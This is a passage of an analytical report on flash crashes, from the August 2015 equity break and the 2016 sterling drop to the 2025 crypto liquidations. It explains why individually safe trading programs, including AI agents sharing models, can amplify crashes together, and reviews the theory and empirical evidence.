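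### Shares and funds, 24 August 2015

A worldwide fall in share prices that began overnight triggered the market break of 24 August 2015. The E-mini fell to its daily limit of 5% before the New York opening, and CME paused trading in it from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% below its previous close, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had risen above its opening price by 9:40. It closed 4.2% lower. These figures come from an SEC staff note whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

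The market as a whole had a reason to fall, but some individual prices did not. That day 657 securities traded more than 20% below their previous close, and 320 of them were exchange-traded products, mostly funds, according to Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. They were writing for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which was defending how it had acted that morning as well as proposing reforms.

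Much of the selling was automatic. In the first half hour, market orders on the NYSE covered 6.5 times as many shares as in an average July session. Many of these orders seem to have begun as stop-loss orders from small investors. Displayed liquidity also fell sharply, with 79% fewer SPY shares waiting at the best prices over the whole day than in July.

Many market makers told the exchange that they had wanted to buy more. Wilson and colleagues list several things that stopped them, most of them safeguards:

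- Some automated systems shut down because prices looked like errors in the data. A program that normally trades on gaps of a few hundredths of a percent between a fund and its shares may treat a gap ten times as large as a fault in its data feed.
- Some firms reached risk limits that the SEC requires them to set, and a person had to override the limit before the program could trade again.
- Market makers feared that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades. A firm that bought a fund at $96.00 and sold it at $96.10 would face a large loss if the exchange cancelled only the purchase and the price had since risen to $103.
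- Short-sale restrictions applied to more than 2,000 securities, which made hedging harder.

Each of these safeguards is sensible for a single firm, because a program that cannot verify its data should stop trading. But on 24 August the strange prices were real, and the systems that shut down were among those whose trading could have corrected them.

Trading halts added to the problem. Since 2013 the Limit Up-Limit Down rule has kept each security's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes. For large companies the band is normally 5% either way, but it was 10% for the first fifteen minutes of the day. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times on 24 August, compared with 39 times on a typical day.

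Prices could therefore fall in big steps before 9:45 but climb back only in small ones afterwards. A fund that fell by the full 10% three times would drop from $100 to $72.90. At 5% a step, it would need seven rises to get back to $100, and each might end in another halt. The day's halts fit this pattern. More than 60% came when prices were rising, and 88% of those came after the bands had narrowed.

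InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,058 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80% of such products had none. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Spreads in SPY and in Vanguard's fund widened to about six times their normal size. Exchanges halted the iShares fund twice, and between the halts its spread reached more than 250 times its average, although E-mini spreads were only about 50% wider than usual. Since all three funds hold almost the same shares, the cause was something in the trading of that one fund, not news about companies. The halts may have caused the trouble or resulted from it.

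Late openings at the NYSE are another possible cause. Specialists there can delay a share's opening when buyers and sellers are far apart on price, and by 9:35 only 38% of the exchange's S&P 500 companies had opened. Funds were harder to value without prices for the rest. In its defence, the exchange points to QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq shares. Those shares all opened at 9:30, yet QQQ traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. This is decent evidence that late openings were not necessary for the problem, though they may have made it worse for other funds.

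They also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. It should halt all American share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%. The index publisher used Friday's closing price for every NYSE share that had not yet opened, so the official index showed a fall of only 5.2% when the shares' actual prices implied about 8%.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) puts the fall at nearly 10% and notes that most of it reversed within ten minutes. The BIS reconstructed the event from trading on the Thomson Reuters platform and CME's futures market.

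| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Heavy selling begins with the pound at $1.2600 |
| 00:07:11 | The pound reaches $1.2494, and spreads are still close to normal |
| 00:07:13 | The *Financial Times* publishes an article on French demands over Brexit |
| 00:07:15 | CME pauses its sterling futures for 10 seconds, and spreads on Reuters widen |
| 00:07:29 | The futures price reaches its daily floor, so nobody can trade below it |
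| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20, and several platforms have no bids left |
| 00:07:41 | The lowest trade on Reuters, at $1.1491 |
| 00:09:29 | CME halts the futures for two minutes |
| About 00:20 | The pound settles about 2.2% below its starting level |

The newspaper article cannot have triggered the fall, because the pound had already been falling for ten seconds when it appeared. The cause of the first sales remains unknown. The BIS could not rule out a trading error or an attempt to push the price down, but found little hard evidence for either.

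Trading was heavy but orderly in the first eight seconds of the October 2016 sterling flash episode. Traders exchanged £252 million on Reuters, mostly through sales that took waiting bids, and the price fell 0.84%. It then fell a further 8%. At the same price impact, that further fall would have required about £2.4 billion of trading on Reuters alone, but Reuters and CME together handled just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the event. This calculation is crude because it treats price impact as constant, but Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017) made a more careful estimate in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* and also found that the later fall was larger than the selling they observed could explain.

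Much of the selling probably came from banks hedging options. Suppose a bank has sold a client the right to sell it £100 million at $1.20. While the pound is at $1.26, the client will probably never use that right, and the bank might hedge by selling £20 million. If the pound falls to $1.22, the client is more likely to use it, and the proper hedge might be £40 million, so the bank has to sell another £20 million. Many banks calculate their hedges the same way, and some automate the trades without regard to the state of the order book.

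The BIS added up what the 12 most active banks would have needed to sell to hedge their options and carry out clients' orders, including stop-losses, as the pound fell. The maximum was roughly £3.5 billion against the dollar and the euro. The need was greatest as the pound fell through $1.24, where trading began to break down, and levelled off near the lowest prices. The £3.5 billion is an upper limit on these banks' selling, because traders can hold back from hedging and not all of the sales took place.

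As prices moved, firms that might have bought were withdrawing. Automated market makers are programmed to widen their quotes and then stop quoting in certain conditions, such as when losses reach a set limit or price data look wrong. Some took part of their price data from CME's futures, so they had less information when trading there paused. Most of the pause overlapped with the worst of the fall, but spreads widened in the same second as the pause began, just after a sharp price move. BIS concluded that it could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the price move.

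Withdrawals lasted between 2 and 30 minutes. Some programs restarted automatically, but many needed a person's approval, and the staff on duty in Asia often had less experience with sterling and lower risk limits. Bank of England staff estimated that the spread also reacted more to price swings at night, widening by 0.02 cents when the price varied by an extra 0.1 cents within a minute, compared with 0.003 cents in the daytime. The estimate rests on only a few days of data and explains little of the variation, but it supports the view that the same burst of selling would have done much less damage in the afternoon.

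No systemically important bank suffered a material loss when sterling fell on 7 October. Several firms credited the lessons they had learned in January 2015, when Switzerland's central bank stopped holding down the franc and it rose about 41% against the euro in 20 minutes. Many firms were content to have withdrawn from the market, even though buying sterling at the lowest prices would have been very profitable. A bank reviewing its own program afterward would find that it had worked, but BIS warned that if firms respond to such events by making their programs quicker to withdraw, this could be rational for each firm but undesirable for the market.

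BIS also compared other sudden currency moves. The yen rose about 4% in 25 minutes in March 2011, and the South African rand fell about 8% in ten minutes in January 2016. Both moves happened in thin trading between the American and Asian days, and stop-loss orders or forced sales added to both. The New Zealand dollar lost about 10% against the yen in two minutes on 24 August 2015, during the turmoil in American shares, and recovered within 35 minutes. Dealers had stopped quoting prices because they could no longer hedge across markets.

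### Crypto, 10 October 2025

In crypto markets, the exchanges themselves run programs that sell into a falling market. Many traders use perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let them hold a large position against a small deposit. Someone who deposits $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. The exchange's liquidation program takes over the position and sells it before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down, which can trigger the liquidation of other traders' positions.

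On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 earlier in the day to around $105,000, then recovered part of the loss. Smaller coins fell much further, and some lost most of their value for a few minutes. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of liquidations affecting some 1.6 million traders within a day. It said the true total was probably higher, because the largest exchange, Binance, published only some of its liquidations as they happened.

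Binance's design made matters worse by letting traders post other tokens as collateral and valuing some of those tokens by prices in its own order book. One of them, USDe, is designed to stay close to one dollar but fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading much nearer to a dollar elsewhere. The exchange's program therefore liquidated traders whose collateral would have been adequate at outside prices. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

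The other choice is what an exchange does when it can't sell a liquidated position in time. Several exchanges then close other traders' profitable positions at a set price, which they call auto-deleveraging. This protects the exchange from bad debts. But a market maker that has bought a coin in one place and sold its futures in another can lose the profitable half of its hedge, which gives it a good reason to stop trading.

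The evidence here is weaker than for Treasuries or sterling because much of it comes from exchanges and data firms, and the exchanges have reasons to play down their part. Bitcoin fell after real news and only partly recovered, so "flash crash" describes its fall loosely, although the term fits several of the smaller coins.

### Slow crashes and a single broken program

In October 1987 and August 2007, similar strategies failed together over hours or days. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers were managing between $60 billion and $90 billion. The Brady Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found that the insurers' rules had required at least $12 billion of sales after the previous week's fall, but that they had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend. Other traders could see that more selling was coming and tried to sell first. People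 still executed many of these orders by hand, so the crash did not require machine speed. The best objection to blaming portfolio insurance is that shares fell in every major country that month, including countries with hardly any of it. Portfolio insurance may explain the size of New York's one-day fall better than it explains the worldwide decline.

From 7 to 9 August 2007, many quantitative funds lost heavily while the overall market barely moved. These funds bought shares that their models rated cheap and bet against those rated expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of a similar kind, which buys recent losers and sells recent winners. It lost nearly 7% over those three days and regained most of that on 10 August. *What Happened to the Quants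 in August 2007?* attributes the losses to one or more large funds selling quickly to raise cash, which hurt every fund with similar positions and forced some of them to sell too. The simulation supports this explanation but does not prove it, because nobody outside the funds has seen who sold first. Even a fund with a sound model could be at risk, because the danger came from how many other funds held the same shares.

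On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital made about four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's later order, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the last one. A flag that activated a new function on the other servers set off old, unused code on that one, which kept sending orders without recognising that customers' orders had already been filled. Some of the stocks' prices moved sharply, but the market as a whole did not. Unlike in the other cases, better testing of one program, or a person who could switch it off, would have prevented nearly all of this.

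A trader's error set off the drop in European shares on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order and passed the rest to an execution algorithm, which worked as instructed and sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Swedish shares briefly fell about 8%.

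| Episode | Faulty component | Similar strategies | Time to the worst price | Missing liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, October 1987 | No | Yes, portfolio insurance | One trading day for the main fall | Yes |
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | No | Yes, overlapping share portfolios | Three days | Partly, in the shares they shared |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Yes, old code on one server | No | 45 minutes of faulty orders | No |
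| US Treasuries, October 2014 | None found | Partly, some fast programs bought into the rise | 6 minutes | Yes |
| US shares and funds, August 2015 | None found, but safeguards misread real prices | Partly, stop-loss orders and shutdown rules | 5 minutes after the open for SPY | Yes, most of all in funds |
| Sterling, October 2016 | None found, but an error is possible | Yes, option hedging and stop-losses | 38 seconds | Yes, bids ran out |
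| European shares, May 2022 | Yes, an input error and weak controls | Not needed to explain the start | A few minutes | Yes, public holiday |
| Crypto, October 2025 | Partly, one exchange's collateral prices | Yes, liquidation programs | Under an hour for the steepest fall | Yes |

The thin order books in the last column are almost part of the definition of a flash crash, since a large fall that reverses within minutes nearly always requires one. The reasons the books were thin are more informative. In sterling, the hour of day explains much of the thinness, and in the American funds of 2015, the market makers' own safeguards explain a good deal of it. The Treasury book, however, thinned on a weekday morning, when it is normally deep.

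Programs with similar strategies played a part in many more of the crashes than faulty components did. That should count against the idea that testing individual programs more carefully would prevent such crashes. But the comparison covers only a few famous cases, and faults in a single program that a firm catches quickly rarely become famous.

### What case reports leave out

Like the reconstruction of 6 May 2010, these reports do not show how often similar conditions pass without a crash. Suppose that all ten crashes in some market began with depth below a fifth of normal. The reports on those crashes would be the same whether depth had been that low on 20 occasions or on 2,000. If it was 20, half of the occasions ended in a crash, and regulators should worry whenever depth is that low. If it was 2,000, only one in 200 did.

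The Treasury investigation partly filled this gap by comparing 15 October with 16 other days, four turbulent and twelve calm. From this, investigators could tell that the large buy orders were ordinary and that self-trading happens every day. But a comparison with calm days does not identify near misses, when a similar order met a similarly thin book and the price held. Finding those would mean searching years of records for the conditions of a crash without a crash to show where to look, and firms have little reason to report their own near misses.

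Case reports also cover only part of the trading. The Treasury staffs had no data on deals between banks and their clients, or on interest-rate swaps, where similar bets are common. Reuters and CME each carry only about 5% to 10% of sterling trading in normal times, and BIS received their data without names. A firm's actions on one platform may have been a response to events on another that the records don't cover. Even complete records of orders and trades would not show the thresholds inside the programs, so investigators can usually tell when market makers left but can only ask them why.

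This section also omits crashes in which programs took no part. On 28 May 1962 the Dow Jones index fell about 35 points, or 5.7%, its largest one-day fall since 1929 in points, though not in percentage terms. It recovered most of the loss the next day. People handled the orders on the exchange floor, and the ticker that reported prices ran hours late. The SEC studied the break at length and found no single cause, as did investigators of the 2014 break in Treasuries. The BIS notes in a footnote to its sterling report that prices also jumped, and liquidity also came and went, in markets that traded by hand or by telephone.

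Thin markets, forced selling and frightened market makers are older than trading programs. Programs have most clearly changed the speed of market breaks, which now take minutes and sometimes seconds instead of hours or days. It is harder to tell from cases whether programs have also made breaks more frequent, because nobody was recording prices by the second in 1962, and a fall that lasted 38 seconds would have left little trace on a ticker running hours behind.

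## Why programs that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Case reports can show that reliable programs took part in a crash, but not whether anyone should have expected the crash. Theory can help with that, because we can use assumptions about each program to work out what many of them will do together. Programs may fail on the same day because they share a data feed or a model, for example. They may also cause a crash without any of them failing, because each reacts to price moves that the others cause.

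### Failing on the same day

Suppose 1,000 programs trade in a market and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, by shutting down or sending the wrong orders. On average, ten fail per day. Whether the failures are related doesn't affect that average, but it does affect how far a single day's count strays from ten.

Each program counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. If the chance of failure is p, this number has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of p(1−p), or 0.0099. The variances of independent programs add up, so the day's total has a variance of 9.9 and a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, of about 3. On roughly 19 days in 20, between 4 and 16 programs fail.

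Now let every pair of programs have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. Each program then adds a little variance jointly with each of the N−1 others, and the variance of the total becomes:

Np(1−p) × [1 + (N−1)ρ]

With ρ at 0.05, the bracket comes to 50.95, the variance to about 504 and the standard deviation to about 22. This correlation is weak. If one program has failed today, the chance that any given other program has failed rises from 1% to about 6%. But 1,000 programs form nearly half a million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

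Equivalently, the average of N correlated programs varies as much as the average of N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones. This effective number of independent programs is about 20 here, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. Adding programs therefore barely reduces the variation, and with ρ at 0.05 even a million programs are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

| Correlation between each pair | Expected failures among 1,000 programs | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent programs |
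|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.4 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70.4 | 2 |

The number of programs that fail each day averages ten and cannot go below zero, so its standard deviation can be 22 only if a few days are very bad. For example, about eight programs might fail on each of 99 days and about 231 on the hundredth. A firm that tested its own program for years would find that it fails one day in 100, just as it would if all the programs failed independently. Testing one program alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the difference lies in when the other programs fail.

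The formula assumes that every program has the same chance of failure and every pair the same correlation. Real programs come in groups that share a supplier or a strategy, and their correlation can rise under stress. The formula also gives only the variance, so the same ρ would fit frequent, moderate clusters of failures as well as rare disasters.

Several researchers have recently applied this reasoning to AI agents. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve System argue that a model shared by many agents is a common exposure that does not shrink as the number of agents grows. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the correlation. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of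 each response explained by the gap between price and fair value. The remaining parts were so similar that averaging over any number of models would cut the variance by only about half, which, by the formula above, is the reduction from averaging about two independent models.

Agreement between models rose with their general ability, but the test used 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, which is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations.

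In the model in Aldridge (2026), *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, every trading strategy can pass its own audit while the combined loss, compared with the best that all the firms could have done, far exceeds the sum of the individual losses. The multiplier is 1+(N−1)ρ, the bracket in the formula above, so regulators can rely on auditing firms one at a time only when ρ is close to zero. Aldridge estimates a multiplier of about 28 for 100 firms in normal years, but that estimate deserves little weight because her stand-in for ρ, about 0.27, is the share of individual stocks' movements that the whole market explains. This measures how alike the stocks move, and two funds can trade the same stocks in opposite directions.

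### A crash in which nothing fails

Feedback gain, g, is the further fall in price caused by programs reacting to a first fall, divided by the size of that first fall. Suppose a 1% fall makes each program sell $0.25 million, perhaps to limit its losses, and each $1 million sold lowers the price by 0.01%. Each program's selling then lowers the price by a further 0.0025%. With 200 programs, the further fall is 0.5%, so g is 0.5.

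An outside shock of 1% therefore causes sales that lower the price by another 0.5%. That fall causes sales that lower it by 0.25%, and so on. The total fall F is shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …), which equals shock/(1−g) when g is below 1. Solving F = shock + gF gives the same formula, because the total fall consists of the shock and the reaction to the fall itself.

| Programs | Gain | Total fall after a 1% shock | Extra fall if one more program joins |
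|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 1.0025% | 0.0025% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.33% | 0.004% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 360 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.26% |
| 380 | 0.95 | 20% | 1.05% |
| 400 | 1 | Self-sustaining | Not defined |

The last column shows why a component test reveals so little. In a historical replay the other programs do not react, so a test can show at most the 0.0025% in the first row, however many similar programs are trading. In a live market with 380 similar programs, the same program would deepen the fall by one percentage point. No program in the table misbehaves, and each sells only a modest amount.

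The gain also depends on market depth. If depth halves, each $1 million sold lowers the price by 0.02%, and 200 programs are enough to make a fall self-sustaining. At a fifth of normal depth, roughly what investigators found in the ten-year Treasury note on 15 October 2014, 80 programs are enough. The volume-following program of 6 May 2010 was part of a similar loop, which ran through volume instead of price and had a gain of only about 0.2.

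### Where the linear model breaks down

The formula assumes that programs sell in proportion to the fall, that price impact stays constant and that no program runs out of assets to sell. The last assumption fails first when the gain reaches 1. Suppose that each of the 400 programs holds only $1 million of the asset. After a 1% shock, they sell all $400 million, which lowers the price by another 4%, and the fall stops at 5%. A "self-sustaining" fall therefore continues until the programs have nothing left to sell or something else changes, and it need not take the price to zero.

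Stop-loss orders do not follow the proportional rule. If 400 programs each hold $1 million and sell all of it once the price is down 3%, a shock of 2.9% causes no selling, but a shock of 3% triggers every program and causes a fall of 7%. Statisticians estimate the gain by measuring how strongly ordinary trades trigger further trades. In this example, an estimate based on moves smaller than 3% would be zero.

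Price impact also changes during a fall. According to *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019), order book liquidity tends to shrink after volatile trading and after price trends, which makes the next move larger. In a simplified order book with this effect, the market is stable while the feedback is weak, but liquidity crises break out once the feedback passes a threshold. A market's own price moves could therefore push it past the threshold even if its gain was well below 1 that morning.

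The linear model also can't describe the recovery, because it doesn't include when buyers return. It can describe how a 1% shock becomes a 10% fall in price, but a flash crash mostly reverses, so part of the price impact must be temporary.

### Why the buyers go missing

*Liquidity and Market Crashes* (Huang and Wang, 2008) offers an explanation of market crashes that requires neither news nor mistakes. In the model, two equal groups of traders face risks outside the market that exactly offset each other, so every trader who needs to sell has a counterpart who needs to buy. Market makers are always present, but the other traders must pay a fixed cost to trade between the start and the end of the period.

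If entering the market costs nothing, everybody enters, buyers and sellers match, and the price does not move. If entry has a cost, traders enter only when they have enough to gain. Unwanted risk makes people on both sides less willing to hold shares, which gives sellers more reason to trade and buyers less, so more sellers than buyers enter. Small shocks bring in nobody, but a large shock brings a sudden surplus of sellers, and the market makers will buy the extra shares only at a much lower price.

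On this theory, automation should have made crashes rarer, because programs make it cheap to watch a market all day. But holding shares through a fall is still risky, and the E-mini's intermediaries kept their positions small on 6 May 2010. The theory also fits some flash events poorly. It predicts sudden falls and few sudden rises, but the Treasury price jumped in 2014. Huang and Wang also set out to explain crashes with slow recoveries, whereas flash crashes reverse quickly.

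In other models, market makers can help more. One is Weill's 2007 model, in which intermediaries wait until the price stops falling, buy as it recovers, and sell once it has recovered. Kirilenko and colleagues found a different pattern in the E-mini data, where both groups of intermediaries were buying while the price was still falling.

Competition over speed gives market makers another reason to offer less. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim set out the argument in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). When public news changes what a share is worth, every market maker's waiting offer is briefly out of date. Each market maker rushes to cancel its offer before a faster or luckier firm accepts it. If five equally fast firms race, the market maker wins only one time in five.

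Suppose a market-making program is offering 500 shares at one cent above their old value when the value jumps by ten cents. If rivals buy the shares before it can cancel the offer, it loses nine cents a share, or $45. With a four in five chance of losing that race, each such jump costs it $36 on average, and it must sell 3,600 shares at a one-cent profit to recover the loss. When jumps become frequent, it has to widen its spread or offer fewer shares. Faster equipment does not solve the problem, because the rivals buy it too. The E-mini data contain signs of such races. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest accounts bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at a price just before that price rose.

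### Borrowed money

Traders who borrow may have to sell even when they would rather buy. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen connect how easily an asset trades with how easily its traders can borrow. Lenders require a margin, the share of a position that a trader must cover with its own money. With $10 million and a margin of 10%, a trader can hold $100 million of shares. If the price falls by 2%, the shares are worth $98 million and the trader has $8 million left, which supports only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $18 million. If many traders are in this position, their sales lower the price and cause further losses, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a loss spiral.

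A margin spiral begins when lenders respond to market turbulence by requiring more margin. At a margin of 12.5%, $8 million of capital supports only $64 million of shares, so a trader holding $98 million of shares has to sell $34 million.

The loss spiral alone produces a large feedback gain. This trader sells about $9 million for each 1% fall, the same amount as 36 of the programs in the earlier example combined. Twelve such traders would push the gain above 1, even if each had a sound strategy and a careful lender.

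Brunnermeier and Pedersen claim only that margins destabilise markets under certain conditions. A lender who knows that a temporary rush of sales has lowered a price can reasonably ask for less margin, since the price will probably recover, but a lender who cannot tell the rush from bad news will ask for more. A program that sets margins from recent volatility usually cannot tell the two apart, and the liquidation programs on crypto exchanges in October 2025 sold without trying to.

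*When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns of a common share-trading strategy in August 2007 with the price path that a model of simultaneous selling predicts. This comparison illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it, because other explanations could produce a similar loss and rebound.

### Risk that comes from inside the market

Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin named the general idea in *Endogenous Risk* (2003). Risk is endogenous when it comes from the behaviour of the people exposed to it. The risk in roulette is exogenous, because no bet changes where the ball lands. Their best-known illustration of endogenous risk is the Millennium Bridge in London, which closed within days of opening in 2000 because it swayed. Each small movement made the walkers adjust their steps in the same way, which made the bridge sway more.

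Banks' risk models often assume that price swings don't depend on how banks respond to them. The models estimate from past data how much a bank could lose in a day, and the bank cuts its holdings when the estimate rises. This is prudent for one bank. If every bank does it, their sales cause the swings that the models are meant to predict, and data from calm periods contain little sign of this. Testing a trading program alone also assumes that the market doesn't depend on how the programs trade.

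The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion from industrial accidents, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. He warned that safety devices can make accidents more likely, because each is one more part that can interact with the others. The trading halts and automatic shutdowns of 24 August 2015 are good examples.

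The feedback example shows why speed matters even when the gain is the same. With 360 programs, a 1% shock eventually becomes a fall of 10%, and the price is down 6.5% after ten rounds, counting the shock as the first. Staff have a working day to find out what is happening if each round takes an hour, but only ten seconds if each takes a second.

Perrow's theory explains past accidents better than it predicts new ones, because he offers no scale for measuring coupling. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" also object that some complex and tightly coupled operations, such as aircraft carriers, have run for years with few serious accidents. But competing trading firms don't train together constantly as carrier crews do, and they keep their programs secret from one another.

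### How other traders damp a shock

The feedback example has so far included only traders who sell as prices fall, but real markets also contain traders who buy, and their purchases reduce the gain. An investor who buys $50 million for each 1% fall offsets the selling of 200 programs. With 360 programs selling, that investor lowers the gain from 0.9 to 0.4, and a 1% shock ends in a fall of 1.7% instead of 10%. If buyers outweigh sellers, the gain becomes negative and the final fall is smaller than the shock.

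There are good reasons to expect such buyers. Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that speculators who push prices away from their true value must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money and eventually leave, while those who push prices back make money and grow. Programs have also made it cheaper to spot a mispriced share and trade on it, and most shocks in modern markets pass without a crash. Even similar traders can help if their shared view is correct. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices tracked true value better as language models replaced random traders, but the result reversed when all the models received the same misleading commentary.

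The argument is weakest when the shock is large. Suppose the investor above has only $100 million to spend. After a shock of 1%, that is enough, and the fall stays at 1.7%. After a shock of 2%, the investor runs out of money and the price falls by 10%, so doubling the shock makes the fall about six times as large. A long record of buyers absorbing small shocks is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in a large one. Friedman's speculators can be right about the value of a share and still run out of money before the price recovers.

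Buyers also need reliable and timely market information. *Market opacity and fragility* (2025) argues that automation can leave some traders without it, so they add less to the market's capacity to bear risk. IESE Business School, summarising related research by its economist Xavier Vives, describes a fragile state in which liquidity no longer absorbs shocks and the investors who most need to trade may pay the highest costs. A sudden rise in uncertainty, or greater caution among the firms that supply liquidity, can cause this state.

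### An estimate for AI traders

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a preprint by Meng and Chen (2026), models how much AI traders enlarge the worst gaps between an asset's price and its true value. The multiplier is 1/(1−r), the same form as in the feedback example, with r = φρβ/λ′. Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation between their signals, λ′ is the price impact of trading, and β is how strongly a wrong price feeds back into the true value, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow.

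Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at about 0.60 and β at about 0.28. From these they estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which means AI traders increase extreme losses by 18% to 54%. In the feedback example, r reaches 0.35 with 140 programs. They also conclude that the danger grows faster than the share of AI traders, because λ′ falls as that share rises.

The central formula has a problem with this last step. The preprint defines λ as the inverse of market depth, so a lower λ should mean a deeper market, in which each sale moves the price less. But Meng and Chen interpret the fall in λ as a thinner market and divide by the smaller λ′, which makes r larger. In the feedback example, the gain is proportional to price impact, so a deeper market reduces the gain. Unless another argument justifies the division, the claim that risk accelerates with adoption has little support.

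The model also does not explain flash crashes. If β is zero, r is zero, and there is no amplification, however similar the traders are. A flash crash is over too quickly for the companies' true value to change much, so β should be close to zero. Even then, programs that sell because the price has fallen can cause a crash, as the 400 programs do.

Meng and Chen estimate the model's inputs indirectly. They infer φ from how similar large investors' share portfolios have become, and ρ from how similarly the AI users among them perform, so both numbers partly measure the same thing. The portfolio data are quarterly, and index investing can also make portfolios more alike, although Meng and Chen try to control for it. They estimate β from how slowly gaps between prices and estimates of true value close, and they acknowledge that this mixes feedback with ordinary learning. Their figures for price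 moves within past crash days come from the model itself, so they are not evidence for it.

One of their tests is more informative. In stressed quarters, differences in returns widened among institutions that did not report using AI, but hardly changed among those that did. We would expect this if AI users share signals and make the same mistakes. The sample contains few stressed quarters, so this is only weak evidence. The range of 18% to 54% depends on these inputs and on the doubtful formula, so regulators should not treat it as a measurement.

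## What statistics on ordinary trading show

Theory does not establish how close real markets come to the point where a fall in prices sustains itself. Records of ordinary trading might help to answer that, because they cover thousands of shares over many years rather than a few crashes. Most researchers who use these records study what a typical trade costs, and automation does well on that measure. A smaller group has searched similar data for signs of fragility.

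### Automatic quotes in New York

Trading costs in American shares fell as algorithmic trading grew, but this is weak evidence that the programs lowered them. Other things changed too, and traders may use programs more in markets where trading is already cheap. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) addresses this problem by studying a change in how the New York Stock Exchange published its prices. Until 2003, clerks on the floor typed in most new bids and asks by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then let software publish the best prices whenever the order book changed. Six large shares moved to the new system on 29 January 2003, over 200 more followed in the next two months, and all the others moved on 27 May.

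Up-to-date prices help a program more than a person, so the switch should have attracted programs. Until late May, the shares that had not yet switched served as a comparison. In a 2008 working paper, Hendershott and colleagues followed 1,082 shares from December 2002 to July 2003. They could not see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to the value traded. In the most active fifth of shares, message traffic rose by about 50% during the switch.

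They measured costs with the effective spread, the distance between the price a trader gets and the midpoint between bid and ask. Suppose a buyer pays $50.02 when the midpoint is $50.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is $50.015. The buyer pays an effective spread of 2 cents. The market maker who sold keeps half a cent, called the realised spread, and loses the other 1.5 cents because the midpoint rose.

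For the largest fifth of companies, the switch narrowed the effective spread by 0.17 basis points, about 5% of its average. This saved somebody buying $1 million of shares about $17. The next table, from slides that Hendershott and colleagues presented the same year, splits the change into its two parts. The figures are changes in basis points for each $100 decrease in trading per message, which indicates more algorithmic activity.

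| Company size | Effective spread | Kept by market makers | Lost to price moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | −0.18 | +0.35 | −0.53 |
| Second fifth | −0.32 | +0.76 | −1.07 |
| Third fifth | −0.35 (not significant) | +1.03 | −1.39 |

The researchers had expected competition to reduce market makers' earnings, but they rose. Trading became cheaper because market makers lost much less to better-informed traders, probably because their programs cancelled outdated offers in time. Competition among the programs may still have been weak in 2003, since good ones took time and money to build.

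When algorithmic trading increased enough to narrow the quoted spread by 10%, the quantity available at the best price also fell by about 4%. Hendershott and colleagues argue that even large traders benefited, because someone who pays a 10% smaller spread on 96% of an order loses overall only if the spread on the last 4% is more than 240% larger. The argument is convincing for an ordinary day, when the next price is a cent away. For smaller companies, the estimates are too imprecise to support a conclusion, partly because most of those shares switched to automated quoting together at the end of the rollout.

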